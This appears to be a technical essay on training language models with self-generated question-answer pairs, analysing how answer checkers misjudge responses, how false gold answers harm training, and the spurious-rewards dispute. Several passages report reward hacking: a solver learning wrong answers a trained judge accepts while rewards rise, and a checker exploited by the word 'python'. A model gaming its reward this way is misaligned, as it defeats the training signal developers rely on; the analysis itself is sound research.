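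Human examples cost the most per item, but the number needed doesn't have to grow with the number of generated pairs. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Few, which uses 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions, or about 2,300 or 11,600. The writer gets up to five of these as examples each time it produces a question. The solver trains on questions of medium difficulty from both the human and the generated sets. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3 model.

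| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, trained on the full collection | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few beat R-Zero at both sizes. The larger R-Few model, using 5% of the collection, slightly outscored the model trained on all of it. SPICE scored higher than R-Few with the smaller model despite using no human examples, but Yu and colleagues copied SPICE's scores from the original paper and didn't rerun it.

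The human examples also kept the questions from degenerating. R-Zero's questions became less varied in the first 50 training steps and then much longer, while the variety and length of R-Few's questions stayed stable. But the examples may not correct the answers. The gold answers to generated questions still come from the solver's majority vote, so a mistake shared across its answers can become the gold answer. Yu and colleagues don't report how many gold answers were correct.

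Some of that human effort may be better used to audit the pairs that pass the filter. In the 10,000-pair example, a sample of 300 kept pairs would contain about 11 faults if the filter's errors were independent of the writer's, and about 29 with the shared errors. The 95% intervals for the fault rate would be 2.1% to 6.4% and 6.8% to 13.5%. These don't overlap, so a developer could tell from even this small sample which case is closer to the truth.

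## How answer checkers misjudge correct and incorrect responses

A question-answer pair can pass every filter and a human audit and still lead to wrong marks in training, because the checker has to recognise the gold answer in whatever form the solver writes it. If the gold answer is "12 March 1979" and the solver writes "March 12, 1979", a strict checker gives the correct response a 0.

### Extracting, cleaning and comparing an answer

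A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it by removing formatting differences that don't affect the meaning, and compares it with the gold answer. OpenCompass' *math verify*, a documentation page for an evaluator built on Math-Verify, states that the program extracts the gold answer in the same way. If the program can't read the gold answer, it can mark a correct response as wrong.

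SPICE makes extraction easier by having the solver put its final answer in a box, which is markup that a program can search for. Without a marker, the program may pick up the wrong part of the response. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran Math-Verify on 100 artificial responses to simple arithmetic questions. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct responses, but also 10 of the 60 wrong ones. Those ten mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer. Ray counted a response as correct only if it marked its final answer, so a more lenient reader might have accepted some of the ten.

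A single character can make normalisation fail. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) found that Math-Verify accepted the fraction 1/2 written in LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, but rejected it when a full stop followed. Yet in its default configuration, Math-Verify accepted all 2,062 fractions that Xin had left unreduced, such as 12/36 for 1/3.

A checker can compare the two answers as text, numbers or formulas. A text comparison treats "8" and "eight" as different answers. A numerical comparison usually allows a small difference. Xin tested a checker with a relative tolerance of 0.01%. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the gold answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the gold answer was 10,000 or more, because one is 0.01% of 10,000. An error of one hardly matters for the population of a town, but it does matter for a calculation with one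 exact result.

Equivalent mathematical answers can look different, and sometimes the question is needed to see that they match. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a geometry problem with the gold answer π/4. The solver answered 45°, which is the same angle, but the rule-based checker marked it wrong. Recognizing the match requires knowing that π/4 is an angle in radians, which only the question shows.

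### Names, dates and phrases

Math-Verify can use the rules of algebra to establish that two expressions are equal, but no such rules establish that "Edwin Lutyens" and "Sir Edwin Lutyens" are the same person. SPICE therefore requires an exact match for non-mathematical answers, which are most of the answers a web page offers. It limits phrases to three words, which reduces the number of possible variants, but even "Newton's third law" can be written in several ways.

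Dates are a little easier because they follow patterns. Another open-source checker, symeval, lists dates and times among the kinds of text it can process. But a rule can't determine whether 12/3/1979 means 12 March or 3 December. Names and phrases are harder than dates because matching them requires knowing that the two forms refer to the same thing.

Liu and colleagues used Math-Verify only for the training rewards. For the benchmarks, GPT-4o judged whether each answer was equivalent to the reference. That is a sensible way to grade a benchmark, but the published scores therefore can't show how many correct responses Math-Verify rejected during training.

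### The eclipse question with and without options

In the alien eclipse puzzle from SPICE, the correct calculation gives 149,707,626 km, while the gold answer is 149,600,000 km. This gap is harmless in multiple choice, and so are small arithmetic errors. In the response that Liu and colleagues print, the solver got the division slightly wrong and arrived at 149,708,489 km, but it still chose option B and received the reward its method deserved.

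If the writer had asked for the number instead, an exact comparison would have rejected the correct calculation and rewarded a rougher one. The Sun is about 400.3 times as wide as the Moon, and a solver that rounds this to 400 gets 374,000 × 400 = 149,600,000, which matches the gold answer exactly.

A wider tolerance would solve the problem for this question but cause errors on others. The correct result differs from the gold answer by 0.072%, or more than 107,000 km. HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation of another checker, gives a default relative tolerance of one part in a billion, or about 150 metres at this distance. With a tolerance of 0.072%, a checker would accept the correct result, but it would also accept the year 1980 for 1979, because those differ by only 0.051%. Tolerances should therefore depend on the type of answer, with none for years and counts. For a calculated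 quantity, the writer could state in the question how far to round.

### Rewards for guessing

Multiple choice avoids these failures but makes lucky guesses common. With four options, a blind guess has a one-in-four chance of matching the gold answer. The chance of at least one match in eight guesses is

1 − (3/4)⁸ ≈ 0.90

On average, two of the eight guesses match. A question far too hard for the solver will therefore nearly always produce a mixture of rewards, and training will favour whatever reasoning came before the letters that matched by chance. The chance of at least one match rises to 99.6% with two options, as in a yes/no question, and is still 61% with the nine options used in *Golden Goose*.

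In one early response to the eclipse puzzle, the solver guessed that a star might be 1,000 times as far away as its moon and chose option A, 374,000,000 km. If it had guessed 400 times, it would have chosen B and earned the full reward without doing any geometry.

The checker is working correctly in such cases, since the letter matches. Whether the result is a false positive depends on what the reward is supposed to measure. Gupta and Joshi point out that if it is supposed to measure valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false positive.

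### Measured error rates

Huang, Zeng and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and had several models answer them. GPT-4o then judged whether each response matched the gold answer. On a sample of 1,000 responses, GPT-4o's judgements agreed closely with those of two people (Cohen's kappa 0.93), so its judgements are a reasonable standard for testing checkers.

For a checker, precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that it accepts. In mathematics, all three checkers tested had a precision of at least 0.99. Their recall was lower:

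| Checker | Mathematics, average of four datasets | Mathematics, hardest dataset | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

VERL's checker mainly compares strings, which is probably why it ranks last throughout. The other two can interpret formulas, but that helps much less outside mathematics. In general science, Math-Verify rejected more than half of the correct responses, though 98% of the responses it accepted were correct.

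The general-science questions come from web content and cover subjects such as physics and finance, so their rates are the best available guide to pairs written from web pages. They are an imperfect guide because some of the answers are formulas, which a rule-based checker handles relatively well, and the researchers don't report separate rates for names, dates and phrases. For a set of mostly names and phrases, I expect recall under exact matching to depend heavily on how consistently the writer words its answers.

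Recall also fell when stronger models wrote the responses. Huang, Zeng and colleagues think this happened because only the stronger models could solve difficult questions with complex answers. A checker that seems adequate at the start of training may therefore miss more correct responses later.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and collected about 226,000 responses that a checker called Prime Verifier had marked wrong. Two language models then reviewed all of these responses and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. People read 200 of these and disagreed with the models about only one.

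More than 38% of the responses that the program rejected were correct, although the abstract of *TinyV* describes this as a percentage of "model-generated responses". There were about a million responses. If the program could extract an answer from most of them, the 87,000 wrongly rejected responses would be roughly a tenth of the correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found a similar share in mathematics, so the two studies agree better than their headline figures do.

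Natural language in either the gold answer or the response was the most common cause of these errors. In one example, the gold answer is "Any odd number of participants" and the response is "odd". In another, the gold answer is a sentence saying that a stopped clock shows the correct time more often, and the response is "stopped". Formatting and notation were the second most common cause. A few cases have the same problem as the eclipse puzzle. For example, the gold answer to a question about two people working together is 6.46 days, and the solver gave the exact value, 84/13. If natural language causes the most errors even in a mathematics dataset, it will cause more in questions about history or geography.

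### How much depends on the configuration

Xin measured only whether a checker still accepts a gold answer after its form changes but its meaning doesn't. The test used 4,990 gold answers and rules for rewriting them, such as adding a space or leaving a fraction unreduced. Any rejection is an error by construction, so no person or model has to judge the results.

| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Main cause of failure |
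|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Text, then number, then formula | 87.3% | No verdict returned |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction (default) | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a paper that names Math-Verify but not the configuration leaves out a setting that can change a large share of the marks. In the default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. A few lines of code to trim the answer before comparison could presumably prevent many of them.

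The table shouldn't be used to rank the checkers, because Xin scored each one only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle. The string normaliser isn't meant to handle unreduced fractions or sets, and it rejected all of them when Xin tried them anyway. The test also counts every rewrite equally, though some, such as a full stop inside the box, may be rare in a solver's responses. The percentages help find weak points, but they don't predict how many responses a checker will misjudge in training.

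Every verdict returned by the checker in the second row was correct, but it returned none for 12.7% of the rewrites because it crashed or couldn't parse them. If the training program scores a missing verdict as 0, the solver receives the same score for a crash as for a wrong answer. The developer can distinguish the two only by logging them separately.

### Wrong marks that look like hard questions

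A developer usually sees only the pass rate, which both false negatives and lucky guesses distort. The next table shows the average pass rate a developer would see, depending on how often the solver knows the answer. It assumes that solvers guess on multiple-choice questions when they don't know the answer, and that they never guess a short answer correctly. The last two columns use Math-Verify's measured recall.

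| Responses in which the solver knows the answer | Four options | Short answer, mathematics | Short answer, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 93% | 47% |
| 67% | 75% | 62% | 31% |
| 33% | 50% | 31% | 16% |
| 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

A science question that the solver always answers correctly has about the same measured pass rate as a multiple-choice question that it answers correctly without guessing a third of the time. Since SPICE gives the highest reward for a pass rate of one half, the writer would earn nearly the maximum for both. It could earn more by choosing answers that the solver words in several ways, without making the questions any harder. A difficulty filter like R-Zero's, which keeps questions with pass rates between 30% and 80%, would keep both questions. It would discard a science question that the solver answers correctly a third of the time, because the measured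 pass rate would fall below 30%.

The checker's errors tend to cluster by question, so its average error rate doesn't show their full effect. If a gold answer has an unusual form, the checker may reject all eight correct responses to that question while accepting all eight to another. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the correlation between failures within a group of eight was 0.53, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. If the checker's recall were 0.47 and its errors were independent, it would reject all eight responses to 0.6% of the questions that the solver always answers correctly. If the errors always occurred together, it would do so for 53% of them. The true figure for web text is probably well inside this range, but nobody has measured it.

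Xu and colleagues saw the effect when training on 5,000 questions that they had chosen because they looked hard, partly based on low pass rates. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked every response wrong for about 50% of the questions in a batch, while the reviewing models did so for only 35%. About three in ten of the questions that looked unsolved had therefore been solved at least once. Selecting for low pass rates may have gathered many of these questions, since a question always looks hard if the checker can't recognize correct answers to it.

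False negatives can also make a correct gold answer look wrong. If all eight responses agree on "odd" and none matches the gold answer, "Any odd number of participants", the writer seems to have made a mistake, and a filter that compares strings would discard a sound pair. Correct responses can be mislabeled as false too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as false labels. 16.4% of these were correct, because the gold answer was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

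A filter that uses a strict comparison discards sound pairs at the same rate as the checker rejects correct responses. The filter in the earlier example kept 7,650 of 8,500 sound pairs. If its comparison recognised only 47% of the correct matches, it would keep about 3,600. Someone who saw only the result might blame the model that wrote the pairs, although a better comparison would have saved most of the sound pairs the filter discarded.

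### Repairs and their costs

Trimming spaces and punctuation from answers takes almost no effort and is worth doing first. It can't help with paraphrases, which are usually handled by having a judge grade the answers.

TinyV, a judge model with 1.5 billion parameters, checks a response only after Prime Verifier has rejected it, and outputs "True" or "False" without writing out any reasoning. Xu and colleagues trained it on 159,000 examples labelled by larger models. Using TinyV during training raised two models' average scores by 2.6 and 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% longer. A version that reasoned first performed about as well, but training took almost 54 hours instead of 19.

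Those gains come from conditions that favour the method. The researchers trained on questions for which Prime Verifier was known to have rejected correct responses, and one of the four benchmarks consists of answers that are hard to verify. That benchmark accounts for nearly all the improvement in the general-purpose base model, whose average on the other three rose by only 0.2 points. That average rose by 1.6 points for the base model that already specialised in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi also note that Xu and colleagues don't report how often TinyV accepts wrong responses.

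Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested the same arrangement with several judges, each checking only the responses that the rules had rejected. Running the rules first helps because small models tend to overthink simple cases. On the easiest mathematics dataset, an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter judge alone recognised 78% of the correct responses, Math-Verify alone recognised 95%, and the two together recognised 98%.

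They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each combination. The first two score columns are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last is the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. All scores come from the best checkpoint of each run.

| Judge for responses that Math-Verify rejects | Trained on DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Trained on Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | Trained on general science |
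|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Untrained, 1.5 billion parameters | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
| General-verifier, trained to compare answers | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| The researchers' own trained judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The untrained judge added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. General-verifier gained most in general science, where Math-Verify misses the most. However, the 3.6-point rise there is only about seven more correct answers. The team that released General-verifier also released the training questions, so it may work better on those questions than on new web text.

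For the last row, the researchers fine-tuned the untrained judge on labelled comparisons, which made it more accurate on a fixed test set. Among responses that Math-Verify had rejected, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. Yet the solver learned to produce wrong responses that this judge accepted. After about 450 training steps on DeepScaleR, the judge's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's marks for the same responses fell. On general science, the trained solver ended up slightly below the untrained solver's score of 36.4.

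Judges usually accept more wrong responses than rules do, even on the fixed tests. The judge's precision on the rejected responses was 0.68, so about one in three of those it accepted was wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on competition mathematics in which a rule-based checker accepted no wrong responses and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. An exception is a reward model in another study, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

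Accepting an incorrect response matters more when the solver can reproduce the error, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward. A weakness in the checker that affects few responses at first can therefore affect many later. A judge added after the rules can only increase the number of accepted responses, so it can't correct the rules' false positives.

Judges that give a verdict directly seem harder to mislead than those that write out their reasoning first. When Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested judges with deliberately misleading responses, General-verifier accepted up to 28.5% of some types. xVerify-3B, which gives a direct verdict, accepted at most 1.1% of the same types. In a training run with xVerify-3B, the rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks, but this was one run with one solver, and a stronger solver might still find weaknesses. A more accurate judge also doesn't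 guarantee much better training. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points in another study.

For pairs from web text, applying rules first and then a direct-verdict judge seems the best starting point, because exact matching alone would reject too many correct responses. The judge should also receive the question, because without it the judge can't determine that π/4 and 45° are the same angle or whether a rounded number is close enough.

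### Testing a checker before training

Most of these errors are cheap to find before training starts. A developer can test a checker on the set's own gold answers and on some of the solver's responses:

1. Sort the gold answers by type, such as numbers, dates, names and phrases, and take at least 50 of each. A single overall rate could hide a checker that works for numbers and fails for names.
2. Compare each gold answer with an identical copy. A rejection means that the checker can't read the gold answer, so no solver could earn the reward reliably.
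3. Rewrite each gold answer without changing its meaning. Add a space or a full stop, reorder a date, write a number as a word, or leave out a title. Every rejection is a false negative.
4. Change each gold answer slightly so that it becomes wrong. Add one to a number, including some above 10,000, or replace a name with a similar one. Every acceptance is a false positive.
5. Count crashes and unreadable answers separately from rejections. In one of Ray's tests, a program accepted none of 80 wrong responses, which looks excellent until one learns that it hadn't managed to parse any of them.
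6. Have people read real responses from the solver, both accepted and rejected, with the question in view.

Artificial rewrites can't replace the last step, because they cover only the differences that the developer thought of. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a project that abandoned its hand-written tests and read real responses instead. One researcher judged 101 responses that the checkers had accepted and 76 that they had rejected, and traced no case to a faulty checker. By the rule for clean samples, the rate of such faults among accepted responses could still be about 3%.

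To estimate a checker's error rates from separate samples of accepted and rejected responses, each sample must be weighted by the size of the group it came from. Suppose a checker accepts 6,000 of 10,000 responses and rejects 4,000. Readers find that 2 of 100 accepted responses are wrong and 30 of 100 rejected ones are correct. This implies that the checker accepted 5,880 correct responses and rejected 1,200, so its recall is 5,880/7,080, or 83%. Pooling the 200 responses without weights would give 77%, because rejected responses make up half the sample but only 40% of the total. Of the estimated 2,920 wrong responses, the checker accepted 120, or 4.1%.

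If the checker includes a judge, the developer should also test it with responses designed to mislead it. During training, the developer should compare the checker's rewards with a stronger judge's marks on a fresh sample every few dozen steps. A growing gap is a reason to stop the run, even if the rewards are still rising. For rule-based checkers, the main risk is that the solver's wording changes. Gupta and Joshi describe sending about 10% of rejections to a small judge to keep the estimated false-negative rate up to date. Reported rates should include the checker's version and configuration, since another team could otherwise run the same library and get different marks.

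## What faulty pairs do to the trained model

Marking errors mostly slow training down when they are random, meaning that every correct response has the same chance of being rejected and every wrong response has the same chance of being accepted. A false gold answer can do more damage because it causes the same marking errors every time the question comes up.

### How random errors weaken the signal

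For random errors, one number summarises a checker:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Statisticians know J as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts wrong responses as often as correct ones, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often.

J follows from the advantage formula. Let c be the share of correct responses in a group, and FP and FN the two error rates. A correct response receives an average mark of 1 − FN and a wrong one an average mark of FP, so the group average is

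c(1 − FN) + (1 − c)FP

Subtracting this from each mark gives the expected advantages:

correct response: (1 − c) × J

wrong response: −c × J

Accurate marks would give 1 − c and −c, so random errors multiply the whole signal by J.

Suppose that four of eight responses are correct, and that the checker rejects 30% of correct responses and accepts 10% of wrong ones. Correct responses then get an average mark of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.1, so J is 0.6. The group average is 0.4, and the expected advantages are +0.3 for correct responses and −0.3 for wrong ones, instead of the +0.5 and −0.5 that a perfect checker would give. A single group can differ a lot from these averages, but over many groups the solver still moves towards correct answers, at 60% of the speed.

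In the competition mathematics comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, the rule-based checker has J = 0.90 and the language model has J = 0.50. If the errors were random, the rule-based checker would provide a signal almost 1.8 times as strong.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled how J affects a whole training run with GRPO. If J is positive, the share of wrong responses shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, training pushes that share neither up nor down, and if J is negative, wrong responses take over. As long as J stays above zero and the model sometimes answers correctly at the start, errors affect how fast the model learns but not the final result. They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed.

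That estimate is too optimistic for the end of training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the marks. When nearly all responses are correct and the marks are accurate, this deviation is small, so dividing by it magnifies the signal. Random errors keep the marks varied, so the division no longer has this effect. With both error rates at 25%, their formula gives half the normal speed when half of the responses are correct, but only a quarter when 95% are. The mean-centred version that SPICE uses avoids this problem by skipping the division.

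Rad and colleagues tested the theory by adding random errors to the marks given to a 3-billion-parameter model as it learned to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But training runs have a fixed length, so slower learning also lowers the final score. At J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. Since J was the same in both cases, it doesn't explain by itself why false positives lowered the score more.

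### Experiments with random flips

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested much heavier noise on mathematics by reversing the marks on a random share of the questions, so that correct responses earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. According to Gupta and Joshi, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.85% with none reversed. J, the share of correct responses rewarded minus the share of wrong ones rewarded, averages 0.2 in that run. With 50% reversed, J is zero and the model didn't learn, as the theory predicts.

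The tolerance did not extend to every model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the questions reversed, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The Qwen model also started at 4.82%, so part of its rise probably came from learning to present answers it could already work out, which is easy to learn even from inaccurate marks.

In other experiments in the survey, the effect of errors depended heavily on the set-up. In one, reversing up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Another used a fixed training length and a penalty for moving away from the original model. Random errors there lowered results by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

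J is also a poor guide when the solver can learn to trigger a marking error. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker accepted any response containing the word "python". The share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the marks were accurate. For pairs from web text, a writer that too often stored option B as the correct answer could create a similar weakness.

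Most natural errors are harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tasks whose tests let some incorrect programs through but still passed correct ones more often. As the theory predicts for a positive J, incorrect programs did not become more common during training. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out tasks differed by only 0.20.

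### Why a false gold answer is different

Calculating J for one question at a time shows what random errors leave out. If the gold answer is false and the comparison works, the checker rejects every correct response, so the false negative rate is 1. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that happen to match the false answer. If that share is m, then

J = 1 − m − 1 = −m

J can't be positive for such a question. The table shows a group of eight responses, three of them correct.

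| Gold answer | J | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a response that matches the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | +0.625 | none |
| False, no response matches | 0 | 0 | none |
| False, one of the five wrong responses matches | −0.2 | −0.125 | +0.875 |
| False, four of the five match | −0.8 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

An average over the whole set hides this. If 10% of the gold answers are false and m is 0.8 for each of them, the average J is still 0.82. That looks like slightly slower learning, but the solver is learning wrong answers to the faulty questions.

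The size of m depends on where the false answer came from. It is close to zero for damaged text but can be large for a mistake that the writer and the solver share, like adding two 20% rises to get 40%. Such a mistake can also affect the solver's answers to other questions, because the solver learns the faulty method as well as the faulty answer.

Reversing all the marks for a question, as Lv and colleagues did, penalises correct responses too. But it rewards every wrong response, and their answers usually differ. If all five wrong responses in the table's group had different answers, each would get +0.375, and no single false answer would become much more likely.

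### Training on answers known to be false

Zhu and Kang (2026) measured the effect of false gold answers directly in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They started from a set of mathematics problems that Shao, Li and colleagues had built for *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which appeared to show models learning well from false labels. The labels were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong.

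When Zhu and Kang read 20 of these supposedly false labels, 8 were correct, because of incomplete gold answers or failed comparisons. They then cleaned the whole set:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed every correct answer it could find for each problem.
2. Math-Verify compared the supposedly false label with that list.
3. GPT-5 judged the labels that still seemed false, to catch differences in form.
4. The researchers read 100 of the results, added any errors they found to the judge's instructions, and repeated the process.

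The last sample of 100 contained no errors, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3%. Removing the 16.4% of labels judged correct left 12,769 problems with false gold answers.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with GRPO on false answers it had produced itself, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME (a harder school competition) and 8.5 lower on AMC than when it was trained on true answers. Training on the false answers did no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box, which suggests that whatever it gained from them was mostly in how it presented its answers.

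The damage increased with the share of false answers. The average benchmark score fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the gold answers were false and by 9.8 when all of them were. If the loss rises evenly between those two values, training on a set with one false answer in eight would lower the score by a little under two points. This estimate comes from one model and one subject, so it is at best a rough guide for web text, but it is probably the most useful figure available for judging whether an audit is worth the money.

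Single-attempt benchmark scores also understated the loss. The model trained on false answers still scored slightly higher than the untrained model when given one attempt per problem, but up to 6.1 points lower when given several. Training had made it more consistent but removed some of the correct solutions it used to find occasionally. Its responses to AIME problems averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 for the model trained on true answers.

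The rewards did not reveal the harm from training on false answers. They were 149% higher on average with false answers than with true ones, because the model already tended to make those mistakes. The benchmark performance of the model trained on false answers peaked at around step 200 and then declined, while the model trained on true answers kept improving until about step 600.

Random answers did even more harm. When the gold answer was an arbitrary whole number from 1 to 1,000, scores fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below those of the untrained model. This is surprising, since few responses should match such an answer and most groups should therefore provide no training signal. It is possibly because GRPO magnifies rare matches. In a group of 16, a single match has an advantage of about +3.9, so a few lucky guesses could drive much of the training. The mean-centred version of GRPO would limit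 that advantage to +0.94.

### Why correcting for noise didn't help

Several training methods are meant to cope with unreliable rewards. Zhu and Kang tested five of them, including DAPO, Dr. GRPO and PGFC, which corrects the rewards for a known error rate, on data where half of the gold answers were false. None improved on plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all benchmarks, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points behind plain GRPO trained on true answers. PGFC failed even though the researchers gave it the true error rate.

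This is because J varies by question. A correction for random errors can enlarge a signal that is too weak, but in a set with false gold answers, some questions have J = 1 and others have a negative J. Knowing that half the answers are false doesn't show which ones are, so someone has to find the faulty questions by checking the data rather than by adjusting the update.

Human errors cause the same problem. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. One researcher proposed corrections to the human-written queries and another checked them. They corrected 372 of the 600 (62%). Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original or the corrected version. On a corrected test set, the models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original version. PGFC again brought no consistent improvement.

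This is the best evidence that the harm extends beyond small models and artificial errors. But the share of faulty queries is far higher than any of the human audits found for generated pairs, so the loss for a typical set of pairs should be smaller.

### The dispute over spurious rewards

*Spurious Rewards* is the main evidence for the opposite view, that the quality of the rewards hardly matters. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on true answers. Shao and colleagues argued that training brings out reasoning patterns the model had already learned in pretraining. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly did not show the gains, which also largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

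*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. The researchers then generated new calculation problems that no model could have memorised. On these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards and made small, unstable gains with random or false ones, but its performance quickly collapsed when the rewards were inverted.

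A third explanation, suggested by Shao and colleagues, is that GRPO training favours the model's existing habits because it limits, or clips, how far one update can change the probability of a response. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) counters that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the responses are and carries too little signal to teach the model anything. The paper also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. It argues that its training data was not contaminated, but this doesn't answer the objection about MATH-500, which concerns the test questions.

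A more recent experiment suggests how meaningless rewards could help. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) rewarded an OLMo-2 model by coin toss in two runs. In one, each prompt was an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, followed by random tokens in place of a question. In the other, each prompt was the random tokens alone. The results differed sharply. The researchers conclude that the instruction brings out useful behaviour and that some random updates then reinforce it. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

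I think the dispute is largely settled for false gold answers in mathematics. Many of the supposedly false labels in the original evidence were correct, and once Zhu and Kang removed them, training on the rest helped the model no more than rewarding formatting did. It is still unclear why random rewards sometimes raise scores. The studies used different models, prompts and clipping, and more than one explanation could be right. The findings of Lv and colleagues still hold, since they concern randomly reversed marks, which are a different kind of error from consistently false answers.

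### False labels with mostly correct marks

A grader using a false gold answer still marks most wrong responses as wrong, because most of them don't match it either. This matters for test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on unlabelled questions, using its most common answer to each as the pseudo-label. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one such run, only 37% of these labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

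If marks based on true labels were always correct, marks based on false labels must have been correct about 87% of the time, since 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.87 is about 0.92. This is plausible for hard questions. Suppose that 6 of 64 responses share a false answer, 2 give the true answer, and the other 56 each give a different wrong answer. The false answer is the most common, so it becomes the label. The checker then wrongly accepts 6 responses and wrongly rejects 2, but it correctly rejects the other 56, so 87.5% of its marks are correct.

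But counting correct marks makes the training signal look better than it is. The six false responses each have an advantage of +0.91, while every other response, including the two correct ones, has −0.09. J is about −0.1 for this question, but training still helps at first because J is 1 for questions with true labels. If every false label resembled this one, the average J would be about 0.31.

In the run that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024. They consider this benchmark contaminated for that model, so some of the gain may come from memorised problems.

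The rewards become less accurate as training continues, because the solver increasingly gives the answers that win the vote. If the false answer above grows from 6 responses to 40 while one response is still correct, only 23 of the 64 marks are right, and J is about −0.63. If this happened on all questions with false labels, the average J would drop to about −0.03, even if the share of true labels hadn't changed. The questions with true labels stop contributing once all responses agree.

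Longer runs do collapse in this way. In one run in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the share of correct rewards dropped from roughly 80% to 48% over some 260 steps, even though the solver was earning more and more reward. In another study, the share of correct responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Average scores can hide the early damage. Pooled over three models, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% were newly learned, while the average single-attempt score stayed level or rose.

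*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces most of the false rewards to answers that were neither common nor rare. When a model answered each MATH-500 question 64 times, its most frequent answers were mostly right, its rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between could be either. A filter that keeps only questions with moderate agreement, like R-Zero's, therefore selects the labels that are hardest to trust.

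A small amount of outside checking can prevent the collapse. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which true labels for 20% of the problems were enough when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

Gold answers from documents avoid part of this spiral because they don't change when the solver's most common answer does. They can still repeat an error. SPICE drew about 82,000 documents over its 640 iterations from a corpus of 20,000, so each document came up about four times on average. The questions would differ, but a page that lists nine planets could reinforce the same error each time.

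### What SPICE's results reveal about its pairs

Liu and colleagues report that SPICE scored higher than anything they compared it with on all four base models. The table gives the averages over eleven benchmarks.

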